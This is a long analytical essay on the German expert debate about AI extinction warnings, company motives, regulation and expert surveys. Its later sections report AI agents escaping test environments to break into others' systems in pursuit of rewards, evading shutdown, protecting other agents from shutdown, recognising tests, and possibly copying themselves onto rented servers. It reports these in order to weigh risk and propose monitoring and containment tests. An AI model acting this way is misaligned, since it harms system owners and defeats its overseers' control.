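Swoboda and colleagues found causation the weakest point in the argument. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute both the investment and the worry to the success of ChatGPT. Executives do dominate the debate, but rich and powerful people in other industries have done the same, usually to play risks down. Against the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google, whose chief executive in February 2024 called biased and inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Companies can't easily ignore present harms, because these hurt their brands.

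Their best example is from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the bill about catastrophic risks, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. If doomsday talk had distracted him from present problems, he would have signed the bill about catastrophic risks and vetoed the others.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the critics' claims are "largely unsupported", but they don't rule out that the warnings sometimes distract from present harms. Somebody who worries about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while somebody who worries about loss of control may think this useless. A developer with limited time has to choose which concern to address.

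They argue that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, citing search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations, but this doesn't show that extinction warnings drew no attention away from those harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper used to print 100 articles on AI a year, 60 of them on present harms, and now prints 1,000, 300 of them on present harms. Coverage of those harms has grown fivefold, but their share of AI coverage has halved. To tell whether extinction stories crowded anything out, one would need to know what the newspaper would have printed without them, which trends alone can't show.

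Their evidence is also mostly American, and few German critics make the whole argument. AlgorithmWatch, for example, complains about research priorities and funding. That complaint could hold even if the warnings didn't cause an investment boom, for instance if they led a foundation to give its next grant to alignment instead of a study of welfare software.

Huw Price, the emeritus professor in Bonn who had signed the extinction statement, answered the same *Nature* editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks and the connections between them, and recommended a joined-up approach. That advice is sensible for a government with thousands of officials but less helpful to a small charity that can afford two researchers.

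### Budgets

AlgorithmWatch gave no figure for fairness research to set beside Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety, but one can compare that sum with investment in products:

$336 million ÷ $25,200 million ≈ 1.3%.

By 2025, the best-known funder of alignment research had given $336 million in total, little more than 1% of one year's investment in generative AI. By this measure, alignment researchers and civil-rights researchers both have little money, and the money is mostly going into products. But a university group that studies discrimination can't ask a venture capital fund to pay for its next research post. It applies to foundations, where $336 million can greatly affect what a young researcher decides to work on.

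German funding figures don't separate research on present harms from research on extreme risks. Federal spending on interdisciplinary work on safe and ethically responsible AI fell by about 16% from 2023 to 2024, but that category could include studies of both biased hiring software and models that deceive their developers. Private money for people who warn of extreme risks was scarce in Berlin, as KIRA's small budget shows.

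In Germany, the ITAS project on systemic and existential risks covered both present harms and loss of control under one grant. The research ministry then funded a continuation that left out loss of control. In this case present harms displaced the hypothetical one, though one project proves little.

### The AI Act and the fear of falling behind

Legislators were still negotiating the AI Act when the warnings came, so any distraction would most likely show there. They strengthened its protection of rights while adding duties for large models. Two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament voted for a text that imposed duties on the developers of foundation models. The same text required an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone puts a high-risk system to use, and it banned software meant to read the emotions of employees and pupils. Neither of these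 protections was in the Commission's draft, and both survived in weaker form in the final law.

Critics have a fair point about what happened afterwards. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, which protect job applicants and borrowers, were due a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. It cited missing technical standards and the burden on companies, not superintelligence, so the dates alone do not show that Europe put the distant danger first.

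In autumn 2023, to protect competitiveness, the German federal government resisted binding duties for AI developers and access for independent researchers. This hurt people who study discrimination at least as much as people who fear losing control of AI. Fear of falling behind seems much more likely than fear of extinction to have pushed present harms aside in German policy, if anything has.

### What the companies did

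Axel Fersen, who published an essay in October 2026 against mistaking warnings for advertising, coordinates the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a peace-policy circle. The Social Democrat Erhard Eppler started it shortly before his death in 2019 because he was worried about the end of the INF missile treaty. According to a press release from the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis (2026), its chairs are the former minister of state Gernot Erler and Ralf Stegner, a member of the Bundestag. So the essay came from people who had spent years working on nuclear weapons, another technology that could kill everyone, and who had no AI company to defend.

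Fersen cites the list of enemies in Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as evidence that the industry fights the warnings. The list includes the precautionary principle, "existential risk" and "trust and safety", which is technology companies' name for the departments that deal with fraud, abuse and hate speech. Andreessen therefore attacks the people who work on present harms along with those who warn of extinction, and doesn't seem to see one group as a useful distraction from the other.

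Fersen also quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who told a conference in September 2026 that "we don't need any new laws". Nvidia earns money on nearly every new data centre, whoever builds it. If frightening people helped sell AI, Huang would have at least as much reason to do it as Altman.

But AI companies disagree about a slowdown. When Dario Amodei called for one on 12 September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta employees, however, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, as Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported.

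One announcement from that day doesn't fit easily with the view that the warnings are advertising. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Andreas Dengel of DFKI had attributed Altman's talk of a singularity to a planned stock market listing, which was a reasonable explanation for a claim about what AI can do. It is less convincing for a warning that comes with a postponed listing. The delay may have suited OpenAI for other reasons, though, and Altman also stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid.

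Company heads may also have had a motive unrelated to advertising, because asking for moderate rules may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsh ones. Berkowitz points out that data centres were unpopular, elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. This motive is plausible, but it depends on voters already being afraid of AI, so it can't explain why executives signed the extinction statement in 2023. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation, now suspected OpenAI as well and dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

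That dare is only partly fair as a test of sincerity. A company that fears a race loses customers if it slows down alone, so it might sincerely want a law that also binds its competitors. But it can take steps alone that put less of its business at risk, and OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising access for outside evaluators.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the laboratories went further. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and releases, and wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, according to VandeHei and Allen's column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), as reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. VandeHei and Allen took these proposals to mean that the builders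 don't trust themselves to control what they are making.

Brockman's name is a good reason not to take such proposals at face value, because he and Andreessen's firm started an election network in 2025. He may have changed his mind in fifteen months, or he may want limits written by candidates he backs. His next donations will probably tell us more about his position than the memo does.

Swoboda and colleagues add a case that suggests a better version of the marketing explanation. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the American stock market regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that only wanted to sound dangerous would have let them talk, but it might want the public to hear about powerful future machines and not about faults in its current product. This would explain the vague sentence of May 2023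 quite well. It is a weaker explanation for Amodei's September essay, in which he dwelt on an actual attack by a competitor's agents and asked for outsiders inside every laboratory.

### How far a motive matters

German experts have warned before about a technology in which they had a professional interest. In April 1957, eighteen leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons for the West German army and warned of what such weapons could do. In the same declaration, they asked for every possible support for the peaceful use of atomic energy, from which their institutes stood to gain, but this interest did not make the hydrogen bomb any less dangerous.

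A motive can still affect how much a listener should learn from a warning. Take someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. Suppose a scientist with nothing to sell would warn with a probability of 80% if it is serious and 20% if it isn't. After hearing the scientist, the listener should believe in the danger with a probability of

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

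Now suppose a company head would also warn with a probability of 80% if the danger is serious, but with 60% if it isn't, because warnings are good for business. Then the result is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%.

These inputs are all invented, but they show that suspicion can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence and the probability of danger still rises a little. A company head's warning would count *against* the danger only if executives were more likely to warn when AI is harmless than when it isn't, which would be strange behavior for a company. Some German critics nevertheless argue as if a warning must be false because the person giving it stands to benefit.

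A warning is more credible if the speaker gives something up to make it. Swoboda and colleagues recall that Geoffrey Hinton left Google mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Similar reasoning makes the Zurich experiments slightly more convincing. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, complains that Hoes announced the result with a dismissive remark about "sci-fi doom", so she was hardly looking for a finding that would please people who warn of extinction. By contrast, the philosophical analysis's second author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Readers therefore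 have a reason to check that paper's steps more carefully, which is possible because the paper sets them all out.

Agreement among disinterested experts can also be weaker evidence when they haven't reached their views independently. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have read each other's work for years and rely on much the same arguments about goals and control, so if those arguments contain a mistake, all three have probably made it.

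## Is loss of control near enough to plan for? How German experts' answers changed

The best-known people who warn about AI share many arguments, so it helps to ask many researchers outside their circle. Brauner, Glawe and three other communication researchers at RWTH Aachen came fairly close to doing this for Germany. Their 2025 paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, compared what 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public expect AI to do within ten years.

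### 119 experts and 71 statements

Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short statements, such as "AI creates many jobs", and each participant rated a random 15 of them. Participants rated how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would consider it, ticking one of six boxes for each rating. The researchers converted the answers into a scale from −100% to +100%. For likelihood, −100% means "will not happen" and +100% means "will happen", so the percentages are not probabilities.

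The table gives the averages rounded to whole numbers, with the experts' first and the public's second.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −61 / −30 | −78 / −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 | −51 / −46 |
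| is more intelligent than humans | −6 / 18 | 16 / 49 | 12 / 5 | −4 / −22 |
| can optimize itself | 58 / 45 | 30 / 43 | 58 / 12 | 29 / −10 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 | −92 / −66 |

The experts thought "destroys humanity" the least likely of all 71 statements. The public also doubted it, but much less strongly. The public leaned towards thinking that people will no longer be able to control AI in ten years, while the experts leaned somewhat the other way. But averaged over all the statements, the experts expected more from AI than the public did, and they thought it quite likely that AI will be able to optimize itself.

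These answers were quick reactions. The median expert finished in 9.5 minutes, or less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. Both groups rated misuse by criminals as worse than the end of humanity, and the experts saw more personal risk in AI that decides on hiring and firing (56) than in AI that destroys humanity. They probably mixed up how bad something would be with how likely it was. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured feelings about imagined futures more than considered judgments.

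The averages also rest on few people. Because each expert rated only 15 statements, the number of experts behind a typical row is about

119 × 15 ÷ 71 ≈ 25.

The six boxes correspond to −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. If ten of 25 experts tick the lowest box and the other 15 tick the next one up, the average is −76. The average is also −76 if 20 experts tick the lowest box and five tick +20. In the first case, all the experts think the end of humanity within a decade is very unlikely, while in the second, a fifth of them lean towards expecting it. Brauner and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check which case is closer to the actual answers.

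Of the 119 experts, 77 were from Germany and ten were from the Netherlands. A typical row therefore reflects the views of about 16 researchers from Germany. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through their own contacts and published email addresses, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Eleven of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI, and 51 called themselves well informed rather than expert.

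The survey found that the average researcher in a mostly German convenience sample thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years. It doesn't show that most German experts dismissed the warnings, since the extinction statement has no deadline and one can think extinction that soon very unlikely and still take the warnings seriously. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would presumably tick one of the two lowest boxes, and so would someone who puts it at zero. Holger Hoos signed the statement although he thought AGI was a long way off, and he might well have ticked the lowest box.

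When experts are asked for probabilities, their answers can be inconsistent. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median answer of 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher, because extinction from one particular cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Still, medians of 5% and 10% suggest that the profession does not dismiss the risk. The survey covered researchers worldwide, so it is only indirect evidence about Germany.

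The Aachen experts also answered before AI agents began attacking outside targets. A first version of the paper was already public in December 2024. For opinion since then, there is only the smaller record of what individuals told journalists.

### The week after GPT-5

Science Media Center Germany convened Hoos, Thilo Hagendorff and Michael Franke on 13 August 2025, the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, and the mood was one of disappointment. Franke saw nothing deeply new in the model's technology and thought the industry had entered a phase of polishing its products. He doubted that anybody could earn much money with real AGI, since small improvements to existing systems already sell well. Nobody asked him about losing control of AI or regulating it, and he did not discuss either.

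Hoos defined AGI as the full range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence, and considered all existing systems very far from it. He wouldn't have been surprised if AGI proved possible in principle, but he cared more about whether anyone should want it. If AGI were available the day after tomorrow, he said, it would be a catastrophe for society and the economy, "to put it mildly", because nobody had prepared for it. He was thinking mainly of jobs and economic power. He had taken the same position in 2023, but this time he didn't repeat his call for a ban.

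Hagendorff's answers are the most useful for comparison because he was the only safety researcher on the panel. His group had used one AI system to try to talk GPT-5 into breaking its rules. GPT-5 sometimes gave out information it should have withheld, but getting it to do so was difficult, and Hagendorff judged the model very safe overall. He ranked Anthropic's competing model somewhat higher and thought xAI and DeepSeek offered only a fraction of that safety.

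The moderator asked whether it was acceptable for large companies to organise the safety of their own models, or whether the state should do it. Hagendorff said that people without conflicts of interest should ideally test the models, and that companies already brought in some outsiders. He did not think the state needed to organise this yet, because the dangers were probably not big enough, but he said that might change.

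He also described alignment as a "fairly successful technical enterprise", but he had no answer for how to align a system more intelligent than people. One idea is to let weaker systems train stronger ones. Experiments suggested that this can work, but he considered research on the problem very speculative. He said that AI agents that build smarter agents were barely observable so far.

### The car and the wall

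A year later, in the weeks before the panel of 25 August 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and into systems belonging to others. At the panel, the moderator asked Jonas Geiping how likely a real loss of control was and what it would look like.

Geiping defined loss of control in unusually practical terms, as literally losing a model. He said a model with access to the internet and to the server it runs on could copy itself onto rented computers elsewhere. He stressed that this was still hypothetical and that nobody had lost a model so far, but he called it a question for the next year, a much shorter horizon than anybody had mentioned on the earlier panels.

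He thought so because models could now work for much longer. Six months earlier, he said, a model could work on a task for perhaps a few hours. Now models could search for security holes for days or weeks, and they found some nobody had expected. The test environments had been adequate for the weaker models. OpenAI had perhaps bought a cheaper system than it should have, because until recently nobody had to ask whether a model could break it.

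The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had been somewhat more reassuring in February, half a year before the panel. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them.

Geiping's second reason concerned training. Developers increasingly use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts huge numbers of practice tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A model trained this way can become very good at solving problems but less good at considering whether a solution is allowed. Geiping described a model that the British institute had tested. In its written reasoning, the model first treated its surroundings as a simulation, then noted that they looked like the real internet, but carried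 on because it could earn points.

Developers can't simply stop training models this way, he explained, because it raised the models' mathematics from poor to university level. Nobody knows how to train a model to solve problems in general but stop whenever people would rather leave a problem unsolved. Developers also align models by showing them many examples of good behaviour and hoping they will behave similarly in new situations, rather than by giving them firm rules.

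Science Media Center Germany had also invited Kristian Kersting, who interrupted when Geiping spoke of the models' "motivation". He objected that models have no motivation, since that would mean having interests of their own. He similarly disliked the phrase "breaking out", because it suggests a prisoner who knows about the prison. In many of these cases, he said, the companies had greatly reduced their safety measures. If a car in a crash test went through the wall and hit a spectator, he said, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at how capable the car was.

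Geiping conceded that "motivation" might be the wrong word and spoke of instrumental goals instead. The model had a test to solve, and getting onto the internet and into another company's system were steps towards that. He thought the wording hardly mattered as long as it fitted what the system did. Karl von Wendt had described this mechanism to the Karlsruhe researchers in 2024, and they later wanted an expert to examine it. Geiping could now cite an example, although a model that breaks into a system to pass a test is less worrying than one that does so to avoid being switched off.

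Kersting's car analogy is a good argument about responsibility. If the wall was too thin, the people who built it are to blame. It works less well as an argument about danger, because cars don't get twice as fast every few months. If they did, a wall that held last winter could now be too thin. Geiping was describing that situation, in which the walls are too thin because the cars have become faster, so Kersting and Geiping can both be right.

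Anne Lauscher, the professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, took a position between the two. She thought a model becomes riskier when it is combined with particular tools and uses, not just by becoming more capable. She said nobody imagined a few years ago that a language model would be given internet access and thousands of tools. But she expected autonomy to increase greatly, because companies expect to make money from it. She said alignment works for most ordinary requests but breaks down in edge cases, such as unusual requests or other languages. Lauscher also discussed present harms. Her research shows that safety filters wrongly block some groups of people more often than others, so a filter that makes a model safer can also make it less useful to those groups.

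The three were closer together on regulation. Lauscher wanted more independent tests because OpenAI's report about its own incident, though admirably open, also brings the company publicity. Kersting said that Germany absolutely needed an independent safety institute, built where the expertise is, and praised the British one. The German institute opened six days later. Geiping thought the balance between rules and free experimentation mattered more for the United States, since nobody in Germany builds very capable systems. He would like AI to become like aviation, where passengers hardly notice how much work goes into their safety.

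Kersting also reused the pizza example with which he had shown in 2023 how much AI still lacked. This time he pointed out that a model can explain how to bake a pizza but has no oven, and concluded that regulators can decide in quite traditional ways which tools and machines an AI system may use. The argument is sensible for a weapon that somebody has to build in a laboratory, but it helps less against software, because a model that attacks a computer already has the only tool it needs.

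Geiping ended his account of the incidents calmly, saying that none of those in the previous two months had caused any damage, so the world was doing relatively well on safety. That seems generous, given that he also thought the break-in at Hugging Face had probably been a crime. He also named some simple remedies. Companies can build better test environments, watch what their agents are doing (which OpenAI had mostly failed to do) and, as a last resort, test a system on a machine with no internet connection.

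### Nine statements in September

Less than three weeks later Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the Science Media Center asked nine researchers what they thought. It published their written answers on 14 September as *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Is slower AI research needed?") (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). Hagendorff, Geiping, Hoos and Kersting had all sat on earlier panels. The others were the machine-learning researcher Philipp Hennig, Björn Ommer, known for Stable Diffusion, the legal scholars Silja Vöneky and Matthias Kettemann, and the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of research that makes viruses more dangerous.

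According to the editors, the researchers found sensible ideas in Amodei's proposals but wanted them worked out in detail and checked, with existing regulators involved. They considered the risks of AI real but hardly quantifiable. An editors' summary can leave out dissent, so all nine researchers may not have supported Amodei's proposals. Even so, the group included Kettemann, who had called talk of extinction scaremongering in 2023, and Kersting, who had spoken of smoke grenades. It would have been surprising then to see either man's views summarized as "real but hardly quantifiable".

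Hagendorff thought Amodei was heading in the right direction but doubted his plan. It required the United States to extend its lead over China, and Hagendorff objected that a national arms race is hard to reconcile with a coordinated slowdown. He added that safety checks take time and could not keep up with the technology.

He called loss of control creeping and didn't expect it to happen on a particular day. In his view, people hand decisions to systems whose individual outputs nobody checks any more, until they lack the time and the technical means to take those decisions back. He thought a chain of small incidents was likely, with people giving up a little more control each time while the alignment problem remains unsolved. He considered a sudden, large takeover unlikely.

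An invented example shows how this could happen without anybody deciding it. A benefits office handles 100 applications a day, and its staff check every decision an AI system suggests. The system works well, so the next year the office takes over the applications of nine neighbouring towns. It now handles 1,000 a day, and the staff can still check only 100, or 10%. A year later the whole state has joined, with 10,000 a day, and they check 1%. Nobody has broken a rule, and the decisions may even be better than before. But if the system started to go wrong, the office would need a hundred times its staff to do the work by hand, and the people who used to do it now have other jobs.

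This picture is closer to what German critics of automated decisions have always worried about than to the stories in *Der Spiegel*. But Hagendorff connected it with the behaviour of agents. He wrote that in experiments, agents already get around shutdown commands, protect other agents from being shut down, and pursue goals beyond their instructions. The damage remains small as long as they have little reach and will grow as people give them more access. He called the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face an example of this and "not an outlier".

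Within 13 months, Hagendorff had gone from calling alignment fairly successful to calling it an unsolved problem, and from seeing no need yet for state testing to backing outside control of the leading laboratories in principle. His two judgments of alignment conflict less than they seem to, because in 2025 he was mostly talking about whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, and in 2026 about agents that act for days on their own. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still be poorly aligned when it acts alone for days. His change on state testing was consistent with his statement in 2025 that his view depended on the size of the danger.

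Hagendorff also had a complaint about Germany that has little to do with Amodei. He wrote that the country doesn't have a single professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense, and that its universities train almost nobody who could carry out independent tests. Lauscher's chair in trustworthy AI presumably doesn't count because it also covers fairness and reliability, and Geiping leads a research group but isn't a professor. If Hagendorff is right, most of the professors whose opinions about loss of control appear in German newspapers specialize in fields other than AI safety.

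### Where does ten percent come from?

The Science Media Center also asked about the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Hagendorff called such numbers false precision and wrote that no procedure leads to 10% and no data support it. Kettemann had made the same objection in March to estimates by Geoffrey Hinton and Amodei, and AlgorithmWatch and the Karlsruhe reviewers had made it in other contexts. German experts seem to agree on this point more than on any other.

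Trying to calculate such a number shows why they object. For AI to wipe out humanity, somebody would have to build a capable enough system, the system would have to pursue a harmful goal, people would have to fail to stop it, and it would then have to actually kill everyone. Suppose each step has a 50% chance if the ones before it have happened. The result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

If each step has a 30% probability, the overall probability is 0.8%, and if each has 80%, it is 41%. For most of these steps, nobody has good enough evidence to tell 30% from 80%, so an honest calculation could give almost any result between those two. That range includes 10%, but nobody has measured the overall probability.

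The same calculation is also a problem for people who treat the risk as zero. A total risk of one in a million would mean giving each of the four steps a chance of only about 3%, which is hard to defend for at least the first step after the progress of the past two years. Hagendorff didn't claim that the risk was zero, and the objection about false precision applies more to the exact figure than to the concern itself.

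He also used probabilities himself when he called a sudden takeover unlikely and a creeping loss of control likely. Such words avoid false precision, but people mean different things by them. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant when they jointly warned of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be attacked. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. An official in the interior ministry who reads that a takeover is "unlikely" might take that to mean 2% even if Hagendorff meant 20%. The official would learn more from a wide range with reasons, say 1% to 20%, than from either the word or a single number.

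Watching what AI agents do, testing them on machines without internet access and letting outsiders into the laboratories are worthwhile whether the probability is 1% or 10%, and would be worthwhile for ordinary cybersecurity alone. The probability matters for more burdensome measures, such as a long pause or the ban on AGI research that Hoos proposed in 2023. Hagendorff could support the direction of Amodei's proposals without accepting any figure, so the German objection to probabilities is not a reason to do nothing.

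### What moved them

The arguments about goals and control were the same in 2026 as in 2023, but AI incidents had occurred in the meantime. Rhein-Zeitung's *Chef von KI-Firma Anthropic für verlangsamte Entwicklung* (2026), a report on Amodei's appeal, noted that people had called for slower AI development for years, and that a recent incident had been a wake-up call and led to the first movement among the big developers. Deutschlandfunk likewise traced the demand for a breathing space to several unsettling incidents in which AI software acted on its own.

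The incidents had this effect because they answered an objection that argument alone could not. Until a system had attacked a target nobody had told it to attack, a sceptic could call the idea science fiction. After the summer of 2026, a sceptic had to argue instead that the safety measures were poor or that the damage was small. Kersting blamed poor safety measures. That explanation may be correct, but it presupposes that such attacks can happen.

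Progress in AI also contributed to the change. Geiping said that a year earlier, researchers would have been very surprised by how autonomously models now work, and that people keep changing how much a system must do before they call it autonomous. He and his colleagues had seen their own expectations fail, which is probably more persuasive than reading someone else's forecast.

Hagendorff's views changed most clearly, while Hoos was alarmed from the beginning. Kersting had already thought in 2023 that regulating AI made sense, and in 2026 he was still more worried that Germans talk only about risks. He compared them to 84 million national football coaches who comment from the touchline and never play. His team had trained a language model that it couldn't release because nobody could settle the legal questions, which gave him a personal reason to be impatient.

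Suspicion of the companies persisted. The Science Media Center's editors told journalists that AI companies have an interest in attracting attention to their models and in warning of incidents in advance to protect themselves from the consequences. Kersting mentioned stock market listings again. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, an interview with the market researcher Sebastian Koth published after the September appeals, begins with the questions of why companies would demand rules that might restrict them and which interests were behind the demand. Critics in 2023 mostly asked whether the warnings were advertising. They now ask who would gain from the rules, which is a better question because it matters even to someone who thinks the danger is real.

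Experts also still disagree about who should act. Kettemann argues in *Wie kann die KI-Entwicklung sicherer werden* that AI companies, above all, could answer the question of how to make development safer and fairer. Lauscher and Hagendorff would rather not depend on the companies for testing.

### What would settle it

Whether something is near enough to plan for depends on how long the preparations take. Germany took 27 months to get from the Seoul summit to opening a provisional institute. A university that advertised the country's first chair in AI safety in January 2027 might fill it a year later, and the first doctoral students would finish around 2032. To justify starting now, the ministry only needs to think there is a fair chance of serious trouble before 2032, and nothing Geiping or Hagendorff said suggests a lower estimate. Even on Kersting's view, someone has to inspect the walls,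 and that person needs training too. This makes a good case for planning for loss of control now, though it has little bearing on extinction.

Several of the remaining disagreements could be settled by experiment. Kersting and Geiping disagree about how much the incidents were due to careless testing and how much to stronger models. Testers could put models released at six-month intervals into the same well-built test environment, with every safety measure switched on, and count how often each escapes. If none does, better containment is enough for now. If the newer models escape more often, Geiping is right that capability is driving the problem, and containment will have to be strengthened again next year. The new German institute could run such a test if companies gave it access to the models.

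Geiping's "question for the next year" has a deadline, which is rare in this debate. If somebody finds a model running on rented computers without its owner's knowledge before August 2027, that will answer it. If nobody does, the answer will be less clear, because a model that copied itself skilfully might go unnoticed. But a year without such a discovery, with much stronger models in wide use, would still be some reason for confidence.

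The creeping loss of control that Hagendorff describes is the easiest of all to check, and it requires no access to secret models. Public authorities and companies could record what share of AI decisions a person still looks at. Once a year, they could also switch off their agents for a day, like a fire drill, and see whether staff can do the work without them. If staff find this harder every year, Hagendorff is right, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

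Unlike the drills, tests of this kind can give misleading results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Testers would therefore have to compare their results with records of what agents do in ordinary use. Companies hold those records, which is a practical reason to place outsiders in their laboratories.

Testing the claim about what most German experts think requires a survey, and the Aachen questionnaire would be a good start. Somebody could ask a random sample of AI researchers at German universities how likely they think a loss of control is by several dates, how sure they are, and whether governments should treat the risk as a priority. Repeating the survey every year would show whether the people on the panels are typical.

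This would provide evidence on whether AI systems pursue harmful goals and whether people can stop them when they do, which are two of the four steps in the calculation above. It would not measure the chance of extinction.
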